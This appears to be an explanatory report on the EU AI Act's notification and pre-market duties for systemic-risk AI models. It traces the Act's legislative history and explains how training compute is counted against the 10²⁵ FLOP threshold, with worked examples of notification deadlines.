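# Notification and pre-market documentation duties for systemic-risk AI models under the EU AI Act

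## What the Act regulates and what would count as a release gate

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its articles deal with particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. Chapter V covers the large models that companies use to build chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. It places duties on the developers of these models, and further duties on those who develop the most capable ones, which the Act treats as a source of "systemic risk".

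Two obligations apply close to a model's release. A developer must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks that a model meets or will meet the condition for systemic risk. Developers that have signed the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 must also give the Commission's AI Office a safety report on the model, called the Model Report. Whether these duties together amount to a licensing system depends on what a rule must do, legally, to hold back a release.

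### Models, providers and the market

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that a model is a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. In a browser chatbot, for example, the model is the trained network that produces the replies, and the system is the whole chatbot. The rules for systems depend on what a system is for. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A from when the Code was still in draft, the rules for models apply to the model itself, however it is later used.

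Point 63 of the Act's definitions (European Commission, *Article 3*) describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many kinds of downstream product. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This amount of compute is typical for training a model with about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A model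 above the threshold may still lack the required generality, and one below it may have enough.

The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A provider need not charge for the model or be based in the EU, so an American or Chinese developer that offers its model to Europeans is also a provider. A business that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only in exceptional cases. Under the guidelines, the modification must use more than a third of the original model's training compute.

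Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The European Commission counts access through an API (a connection that lets other software call the model), downloads, cloud services and integration into an app. It also counts internal uses that are essential to a product or service for third parties or that affect the rights of people in the Union, so the definition can cover models that companies never release. A rule meant to hold a model back has to work before the model is first made available.

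Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Yet a duty to report that a model *will* meet the condition for systemic risk makes little sense unless it can arise during development. The European Commission reads the two provisions together to mean that certain duties, including notification and the assessment of systemic risk, apply during the development of models that a provider intends for the market. It argues that companies allocate computing power well in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will meet the condition. On this reading, the regulator should learn of a model early, which is useful but does not amount to a power to block its release.

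### Ordinary models and systemic-risk models

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

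That stricter class is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, or systemic-risk model for short. Under Article 51, a model enters the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced models have shown. Which models qualify therefore depends on the state of the art, and the Commission accepts that the class's membership may change over time.

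The Act also defines systemic risk. It is a risk that is specific to those high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain, through the products that other firms build on the model. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples are a model that makes it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons and a loss of control over a model that acts autonomously.

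Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

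### The supervisor and the rank of the rules

The AI Office supervises these providers. It is part of the Commission, not an agency with its own legal standing. Under Article 3(47), every reference to the AI Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission, so a decision by the AI Office about a model is legally a decision by the Commission.

Three kinds of text are relevant to a provider, and their legal force differs. The Act is a regulation, "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", in the closing formula that Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* reproduces, so national parliaments don't have to turn it into domestic law first. The European Commission's guidelines do not bind providers or courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines still matter because the Commission has announced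 that it will base its enforcement on them. A provider that disagrees with them can ignore them and argue the point in court later, at its own risk.

The Code of Practice is voluntary. Signatories may rely on it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55, while other providers must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. So if the Code requires signatories to finish something before release, a company that has not signed may meet the underlying duty in another way. Signing does not create a legal presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for providers that follow a European harmonised standard, a technical norm that an official standards body has adopted at the Commission's request. However, the Commission may count a provider's commitments under the Code in the provider's favour when it sets a fine.

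The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates on which the rest depends:

- **1 August 2024:** the Act enters into force.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties for providers of general-purpose AI models begin to apply.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission's powers to enforce those duties begin to apply.

For a year, providers had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce with fines. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards for them were late. The amendment did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

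### What would count as a release gate

A release gate is a rule that bars a provider from releasing a model until some condition is met. Laws on dangerous or complicated products use several mechanisms that people loosely call "pre-market control", but only some of them block release in this way.

| Kind of rule | Effect on the release | Release gate? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Unlawful until a regulator consents | Yes |
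| Waiting period | Unlawful until a fixed time has passed | Yes |
| Prior step | Unlawful until the provider has completed a set task | Yes |
| Reporting duty | The provider owes information, but the release does not depend on the regulator's reaction | No |
| Stop power | The release may go ahead, and the regulator can restrict or reverse it afterwards | No |

Medicines are the standard example of an approval requirement. A company may not market a new medicine in the EU until a public authority has granted a marketing authorisation, so the medicine stays off the market if the authority never answers. For many new drugs, the European Medicines Agency assesses the evidence on quality, safety and efficacy, and the Commission then decides.

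The Act does require a pre-market step for high-risk AI systems, such as tools for hiring or scoring exams. Before placing such a system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure to show that the system meets the Act's requirements (recital 123, SpringLex edition). For most of the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, the provider carries out this assessment without an outside body, under the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43*.

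Under the amended timetable, that gate will take effect in December 2027 for Annex III systems and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It shows that a release gate can exist without an authority that approves each release. The provider of a CV-sorting tool will not need anyone's permission, but releasing the tool before the assessment will be unlawful in itself.

Waiting periods are rarer in the Act, and the nearest example applies to testing, not release. Under Article 60, a company that wants to test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before launch must submit a plan to the national authority. If the authority has not answered within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, except in countries whose law does not recognise approval by silence. A waiting period like this stops the company from acting until it ends, whereas a deadline requires the company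 to act by a certain date but does not by itself stop it from doing anything else in the meantime.

So the lawmakers had wording available for release gates, and they wrote a small one into Chapter V. Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the Union "prior to placing" its model on the market. This is a prior step by the definition above, and it covers most of the world's leading developers. Releasing a model without a representative breaches the Act. The appointment requires a written mandate but no finding about safety, so a provider could appoint a representative and still release a dangerous model. The representative must verify that the provider has met its duties. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking them, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

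A prior step can be harder to distinguish from a reporting duty. Suppose a rule requires a provider to send the regulator a document before launch. If the law forbids the launch until the provider has sent the document, the rule is a gate, even though submission alone satisfies it. If the law only sets a deadline, and missing it breaks the rule but doesn't make the release unlawful, the rule is a reporting duty with an early deadline. Both can look identical in a compliance calendar, but the difference matters when a company misses the date and still wants to launch.

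The duty to mitigate systemic risk in Article 55 can give a provider a legal reason to delay release, because releasing a model with serious risks it has done nothing about would breach that duty. The European Commission comes close to this conclusion for open-source models. It says that safeguards are harder to apply once anyone can download a model, and that providers "may need to" assess and mitigate the risks before such a release. But Article 55 does not define when mitigation is complete. The provider of a high-risk system ends its assessment by signing a declaration of conformity, while the provider of a systemic-risk model judges for itself whether it has done enough, and the regulator may dispute that judgement later. The duty is therefore a standard of conduct that has some effect before release, but it is weaker than a required pre-release step with a defined end.

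Stop powers also work partly because providers anticipate them. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* sets out that, since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that expects such a request may well hold a model back voluntarily. That does not count as a gate under the test, because the company could lawfully have released the model. The difference between a stop power and a gate may be slight for a model behind an API, since the provider can switch off access. It is large for a model whose parameters are free to download, because a recall does not reach the copies other people have already made.

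## 2021 to 2024: how lawmakers came to require notification and not approval

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices, set strict rules for high-risk uses and required transparency for some low-risk ones. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Commission estimated that high-risk applications would make up no more than 5% to 15% of the total, a figure meant to answer critics who feared overregulation. The proposal had no rules for models that can serve almost any purpose, and such models had no obvious place in a scheme based on use.

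The Act could pass only if the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, agreed on a text with the directly elected European Parliament. Both added rules on general-purpose AI before they began negotiating.

### What the Council and the Parliament added

The Council's position on general-purpose AI shifted as its presidency rotated between governments, as Kohn and van Neerven (2023) describe in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* Slovenia wanted to leave general-purpose AI outside the Act until someone sold or used it for a regulated purpose. France proposed some duties for general-purpose AI that could be used as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Czech presidency then proposed applying all the high-risk obligations to such AI.

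In December 2022 the governments settled on a common position, which the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) called a "delicate balance". They left the details to the Commission, which would first assess the likely impact and then use an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation, to specify how the high-risk rules should apply, according to *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before release, so this plan could have required one for some general-purpose systems. The requirement would have depended on whether a system might be used in hiring or credit scoring, not on how capable the underlying model was.

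The European Parliament instead added duties for the models themselves to its version of the law. Its Article 28b, adopted in June 2023, covered every "foundation model", then the usual term for what the Act now calls a general-purpose AI model. Members backed the whole package of amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Parliament's official summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

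Article 28b would have required the provider of a model to meet several requirements "prior to making it available on the market". The provider would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It would also have had to check its training data for bias, test the model extensively, write technical documentation, run a quality management system and register the model in a public EU database. The database entry would have covered the data sources, the computing power and time used for training, the test results and the known risks, with an explanation of any risk the provider could not mitigate. These requirements would also have applied to open-source models.

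By the test set out earlier, this was a prior-step release gate. A provider would have broken the law by launching a model that was unregistered or fell short of the requirements. The law firm Fieldfisher predicted in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* that models such as GPT-3 and PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market immediately if the text had been in force. That may overstate the effect, because many of the requirements were vague, such as "appropriate levels" of safety, and the provider would have been the first to judge whether its model met them. No authority would have had to examine the model or approve its release.

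The Parliament explained why it stopped there in two recitals (paragraphs in a law's preamble that explain its purpose). In one, it stated that the new duties did not turn foundation models into high-risk systems. In the other, it wrote that "expertise in conformity assessment is lacking" for these models and that methods for third-party audits were still under development. It therefore relied on developers' internal assessments, with independent evaluators as one possible safeguard. This objection to outside clearance was practical and would weaken as auditors gained experience.

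### The proposals to license frontier models

Some researchers were more open to requiring a regulator's approval. Anderljung and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), published a month after the Parliament's vote, discusses licensing the most capable ("frontier") models at two stages. A developer would need a deployment licence before releasing a new model widely, much as companies need permission in other high-risk industries. To get a development licence, which would apply earlier, a developer might have to show that it can protect its models from theft, keeps a register of safety incidents and assesses the risks before each new training run.

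The argument for a deployment licence is that the check happens before the public is exposed to the model, which matters most for models with downloadable parameters. But a check at release is too late if someone has already stolen or leaked the model, which is the argument for a development licence. Even so, Anderljung and colleagues wrote only that licensing "may become warranted" if models began to pose risks to public safety above a high threshold of severity.

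Critics in the EU debate also raised the main objections to approval, but against much lighter rules. A regulator that grants licences needs a standard to apply and staff who can apply it, and the Parliament had just concluded that the expertise was missing. Without a clear standard and capable staff, an authority may approve unsafe models or delay safe ones for no good reason. Licensing could also entrench the leading companies, because a large company can bear the cost of a long approval procedure more easily than a start-up can. Neither objection refutes the case for licensing, but the first was hard to answer in 2023 because nobody could say what a model would have to do to pass.

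One industry proposal fell between self-assessment and a licence. EAIF, a federation of European AI associations, recommended in its *Statement GPAI AI Act* (2024) that developers of "closed" models submit to regular external red-teaming before market entry. Closed models were those that did not meet the statement's transparency conditions. The AI Office would vet the testers but would not approve the models themselves. Developers who published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would face no further obligations.

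### November 2023: the dispute over binding rules

The Council, the Parliament and the Commission negotiate the final text of a law in meetings called trilogues. On 24 October 2023 they seemed close to agreeing on a tiered approach, with stricter duties only for the most powerful models. In doing so, the Parliament gave up its plan to apply the same rules to every foundation model. Kohn and van Neerven report that the Spanish presidency followed up with a draft on 5 November. The draft would have required providers of the most powerful models to register them in the EU's public database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits.

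Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* describes new powers that the presidency also proposed for the Commission. The Commission could have demanded access to a model during an investigation, and for "high-impact" models it would have had to use red teams, either its own or qualified outside ones. If it found a violation, it could have ordered the provider to comply or imposed sanctions. The proposal made official testing part of supervision and did not tie it to permission for release.

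The talks broke down a few days later, on 9 or 10 November (accounts differ). At a technical meeting, several large member states, including France and Germany, asked for the whole approach to foundation models to be withdrawn, according to *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, published by the privacy association IAPP. The Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP that when he left the room he would have given the Act a "0% or 10% chance" of passing (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

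The French and German governments had domestic companies in mind. France's Mistral, a start-up, and Germany's Aleph Alpha feared that binding rules would put them at a disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors. Italy, France and Germany then set out an alternative in a non-paper (an informal discussion document), *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, and opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any division into two tiers.

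They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short document on the model's capabilities and limits, including details such as its number of parameters and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, and the EU could introduce them later only if developers repeatedly broke the code and failed to correct the problem. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), which carried the Reuters report on the paper, described these commitments as "voluntary, but binding", though it is hard to see how they could have been binding without sanctions. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* said a graduated compromise now seemed less likely.

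The Commission proposed a compromise on 19 November. Its text kept the two tiers but softened the duties, relied on model cards and codes of practice, and mentioned no sanctions. Nine days later the Spanish presidency sent the member states a fuller draft, printed in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The presidency told governments that the draft contained "only very limited obligations". It already had most of the procedure that is now in the Act. Providers would notify the Commission within two weeks and could rebut the classification, and the Commission would designate systemic-risk models and publish a list of them. The presidency had dropped its earlier requirement that providers register these models in the public database.

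The final trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December, and the negotiators settled the rules on models within the first 22 hours. Agence Europe concluded that the Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" over the codes of conduct. That is right about binding law, since the duties became enforceable and two tiers remained. However, the clause that would have required providers to meet all of their duties before releasing a model did not survive.

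### Why lawmakers chose compute as the trigger

The Parliament's text of June 2023 already included the idea of monitoring large training runs. It proposed an independent AI Office that would issue guidelines on what counts as a large training run and keep a record of known cases. In a position paper for the trilogue, the advocacy group RCG went further and asked lawmakers to create a class of "frontier models", defined at first by compute thresholds. In the autumn, the negotiators disagreed about who should set the criteria. The Council wanted the Commission to do so within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while the Parliament wanted such an important decision made in the Act itself.

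Under the presidency's draft of 28 November, a model would automatically fall into the stricter class if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The draft also allowed the Commission to designate other models based on their number of parameters, the size or quality of their training data, the cost of training and their scores on performance benchmarks.

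In December the negotiators lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and moved the number of business users to the criteria for designation, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), which drew on a document seen by the news site Euractiv. The lower threshold covers more models. For example, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have fallen below the November threshold but exceeds the one in the Act. A model gains business users only after its release, so a notification based on their number would always have come too late to warn the regulator.

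Compute suits an early warning better than benchmark scores do, because a developer has to reserve the hardware in advance, while benchmarks require a trained model. Developers also know the number of parameters and the amount of data early on, but training compute reflects both in a single figure. It is also a rough measure of cost. In late 2024, the European Commission estimated that a training run at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, which at the time limited the class to a handful of companies.

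Compute does not measure danger, and the Commission accepts that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks, for example because they reach many people or because other software extends what they can do. Lawmakers therefore made the threshold a presumption that a provider can contest, and let the Commission add models and change the figure. A rough threshold is easier to defend when crossing it leads to notification and further duties than if it barred a model from the market.

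### Whether anyone tabled an approval step

No article on general-purpose AI in the Council's position, the Parliament's Article 28b or the presidency's draft of 28 November made a model's release depend on a regulator's consent. The non-paper is indirect evidence that no licensing scheme was under discussion. Italy, France and Germany would have had every reason to attack one, yet they objected only to untested norms and to the two tiers. Trilogues take place behind closed doors, so a negotiator may have raised the idea in conversation. Judging by the documents, though, no EU institution formally proposed an approval step for these models, so lawmakers did not reject one.

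Lawmakers considered two controls weaker than approval. The Parliament looked at third-party conformity assessment and decided that the methods were not ready. It also proposed that providers comply and register before release, but the negotiators dropped that requirement between October and December 2023. Three of the largest member states were resisting any binding rules at the time, which probably left the Parliament little room to insist on it.

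### The purposes stated in the recitals

Recitals 111 to 114 of the final Act set out what lawmakers wanted from the rules that remained. Under Recital 111, compute is one of several approximations of a model's capabilities, and the Commission should adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Under Recital 113, the Commission should have the power to designate models that a provider has failed to notify.

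Recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Recital 112*, gives the purpose of notification. The information helps the AI Office "to anticipate the placing on the market" of systemic-risk models, and providers can start to engage with the office early. Lawmakers considered this especially important for models that a developer plans to release as open source. The final Act reflects this aim more closely than the November draft, in which the two-week notification period began only once a model had met the threshold. The period can now also begin when it "becomes known" that a model will meet the threshold. However, recital 112 does not give the AI Office a right to make the provider wait.

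Recital 114 comes closest to setting a condition for release. Under it, providers of systemic-risk models should carry out the necessary evaluations, in particular before first placing a model on the market, and should document adversarial testing by their own staff or by independent outsiders. Article 55, the binding provision, requires evaluation and adversarial testing but doesn't specify when either must happen. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain. The Commission could therefore cite recital 114 against a provider that evaluated a model only after releasing it. But the recital offers little support for making a provider wait for a decision on the results, since it leaves the testing to the provider and gives the AI Office no role in it.

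## The two-week notification: when the clock starts and how compute is counted

The early warning described in recital 112 depends on Articles 51 and 52. Neither article explains how a developer should count compute, or when it "knows" that a model will pass the threshold. The Commission filled most of these gaps in its July 2025 guidelines.

### The condition and the presumption

Article 51(1)(a) classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that this standard changes with the most advanced models. A model that would have qualified in 2024 might not qualify if its developer notified the Commission today.

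The Commission has not yet specified the tools and benchmarks for this test, so in practice providers rely on the presumption in Article 51(2) for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider that disputes the presumption has to produce evidence against it.

Article 52(1) ties the duty to notify to high-impact capabilities and does not mention compute. Read literally, it would require a notification from a developer whose model matched the best in the world after using only 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The summary above the text in the European Commission's *Article 52* supports this reading, since it refers to "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities". But under the guidelines, a notification is currently required only if the model passes the compute threshold or results from a large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. To add another trigger, such as a benchmark score, the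 Commission would have to adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block.

The narrower reading gives developers certainty, because nobody can say exactly when a model becomes as good as "the most advanced" ones. But the Commission would not automatically learn of a very capable model that needed little compute, even though the model would still belong to the systemic-risk class and its provider would still have to assess and mitigate the risks.

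### When the two weeks begin

A provider must notify "without delay and in any event within two weeks", so one that has the figures ready on the first day should not wait until the fourteenth. The period begins when the model meets the requirement or when "it becomes known that it will be met".

These two events may be months apart, and Article 52 does not specify which one starts the two-week period. Under the guidelines, the earlier one does. A developer could argue that the word "or" allows it to wait for the later one, but that argument is weak because it would make the reference to future models pointless.

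The European Commission also interprets "becomes known" as a lower standard than knowledge in the ordinary sense. A notification may be due before training ends if the provider "can reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to pass the threshold. Because developers reserve computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. This is the main run, in which a model acquires its general abilities from a large amount of data, not one of the smaller experiments that often come before it.

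If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider has at most two weeks to notify. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use, and notify if the forecast rises above that threshold. A decision to add more data halfway through a run may therefore start the clock. A court could still hold that a provider does not yet know it will cross the threshold when crossing is only likely, but a provider that waits on that basis risks notifying late.

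Monitoring continues after release because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main pre-training run, including later fine-tuning, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Compute adds up across versions, so a model that was below the threshold at launch can pass it through further training. The notification then comes too late to help the AI Office anticipate the model's release. The guidelines do not say so explicitly, but treating all versions as one model suggests that a provider that has notified the Commission of a model does not have to notify it again for each later version built on the same pre-training run, even if a later version is much more capable.

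The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. For models that developers were then planning or training, or had finished but not released, the two weeks started on that date, and the Commission expected notifications by 16 August.

### What the provider has to send

Article 52(1) requires "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". Under the guidelines, this mainly means the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures (such as 2.3 × 10²⁵), and a description of how the provider arrived at the estimate, including any approximations it made where it lacked precise information.

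The list omits safety tests, planned safeguards and an intended release date. Some of these omissions are unavoidable, since a model that exists only as a plan has no test results. The missing release date is harder to explain, because the notification is meant to help the AI Office anticipate releases. The office may learn that a company is about to train a very large model without learning when Europeans will be able to use it. The office can ask for the date. A provider that contests the classification has to send much more information.

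### Which computing counts

Recital 111 of the AI Act includes in the compute total all computing meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines turn this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, and give examples of what to include and leave out.

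| Computing used to ... | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Update the model's parameters, in pre-training or fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generate synthetic training data that is not public | Yes, including discarded data |
| Train other models whose parameters the provider merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluate or red-team the model | No |
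| Run research experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Train a larger "parent" model that this one learns to imitate | No |
| Train auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers during training | No |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it could not have selected the 10 without the rest. Compute is also added together when models are merged. If a developer combines the parameters of two models, each trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the merged model's count is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which passes the threshold even though neither original did.

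The most important exclusion is the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, a technique in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, the parent. The compute used to generate the parent's outputs for this purpose does seem to count, as synthetic data generation, if the outputs are not public, but it is usually much smaller. If the parent's training counted too, nearly every small model from a leading company would fall into the systemic-risk class. Because it is excluded, a distilled model can acquire much of a frontier model's ability while its official compute count stays low.

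The compute a model uses to answer questions after release does not count either, because the recital covers only compute used before deployment. A developer can therefore make a model more capable by letting it reason longer before answering, without adding to the total.

### Two ways to estimate the total

Providers may choose any method of estimating compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainties. The guidelines describe two common methods.

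The hardware-based approach starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, which is the share of that peak speed the chips achieve. Utilisation stays well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from each other.

The architecture-based approach starts from the model:

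C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula 6 × P × D, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the pieces of text the model processes in training. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: about two when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software calculates how to correct the parameters. This shortcut applies to large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other designs, the provider has to calculate the number of operations in each pass and multiply it by the number of passes.

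All operations count equally toward the threshold, whatever their numerical precision. Many chips perform 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit may reach the threshold in about half the time.

### A worked example

Take a provider with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The guidelines put the peak speed of one such chip at 989 teraFLOP (989 trillion operations) per second. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs

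20,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

It therefore reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after about 1.26 million seconds, or 14.6 days. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need only 2.9 days. Either cluster would use about 7 million chip-hours to reach the threshold. If utilisation were 50%, as in the Commission's examples, the smaller cluster would take 11.7 days.

Suppose the provider settles its plan on 1 February, starts the main run on 1 March, trains for 90 days and releases the model on 1 September after fine-tuning and testing.

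| Event | 20,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate shows that the run will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 February | 1 February |
| **Last day to notify** | **15 February** | **15 February** |
| Main training run starts | 1 March | 1 March |
| Running total passes 10²⁵ FLOP | 15 March | 3 March |
| Last day to notify if the provider could not have known earlier | 29 March | 17 March |
| Main training run ends | 30 May | 30 May |
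| Total compute for the run | 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Release | 1 September | 1 September |

The notification is due two weeks before training starts and more than six months before release. Even a provider that could not have foreseen the result would have to notify about two months or more before training ended.

A model close to the threshold gives a less tidy result. Suppose that a developer plans a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data. The architecture-based approach gives

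6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) = 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The developer knows both numbers before training starts. If it settles them on 1 February, the notification deadline is again 15 February. If it instead waited until the model passed the threshold, it would already have processed 98% of the data. On 20,000 chips the run takes 14.9 days, so a deadline two weeks after the crossing would fall well after the end of training. On 100,000 chips the run takes three days, so even an estimate made on the first morning would put the deadline eleven days after the run ended. For a small, fast run, the regulator receives notice during training only if the developer estimates early or notifies "without delay" instead of using the full two weeks.

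With the 30% margin, an estimate of 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP is compatible with a true figure anywhere between about 7.1 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵. The duty to notify depends on the developer's best estimate, even though the true total may be on the other side of the threshold. A developer with this estimate therefore has to notify, while one whose honest estimate is 9 × 10²⁴ need not notify yet.

Generating synthetic data can also push a model over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion, the same model would need 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold of 10²⁵. Suppose the developer uses another model of the same size to generate 5 trillion tokens of private text and includes only the best tenth in the 16 trillion. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter and token, so this adds about 10²⁴ FLOP. The total rises to 1.06 × 10²⁵, and the developer has to notify.

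### When someone else modifies the model

The limit for companies that modify someone else's model is one-third of the compute used to train the original model. The European Commission chose a relative limit because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed limit would have allowed far more extensive changes to small models than to large ones.

If a company modifies a systemic-risk model using more than one-third of the original's training compute, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The company must then notify the Commission, even if the modification alone used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. For example, if the original took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the one-third threshold is 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for further training exceeds that threshold and becomes the provider of a systemic-risk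 model.

Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original model took because its developer has not told them. If they cannot estimate it either, the guidelines replace the unknown figure with the legal threshold. For a systemic-risk model, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the model above therefore has to notify only if it does not know the original figure, which gives it a good reason to ask the developer.

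Modification can also bring a model into the systemic-risk class when the original was outside it. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company becomes a provider because it has used more than a third of the original compute. The count includes the original model's training, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the presumption of systemic risk applies. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the one-third criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

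### The threshold against present evidence

Critics now say that the December 2023 threshold captures too many models. The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably reached it, and another 22 that it believes fell short but cannot rule out. Its table contains no model newer than about mid-2025, so the number in late 2026 is certainly higher. The list includes models that are now far behind the frontier, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Inflection-2, whose developer reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

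Most of these figures are rough. Where developers publish too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute from a model's benchmark scores. This method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, while the Act allows providers an error of 30%. Outsiders can therefore spot a model far above the threshold, but they cannot reliably verify a provider's claim to be just below it.

The number of models above the threshold will keep growing if the threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that even a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would capture about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its lower and upper scenarios for 2027 give about 10 and 80. These projections assume that developers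 keep scaling up training runs much as they have so far.

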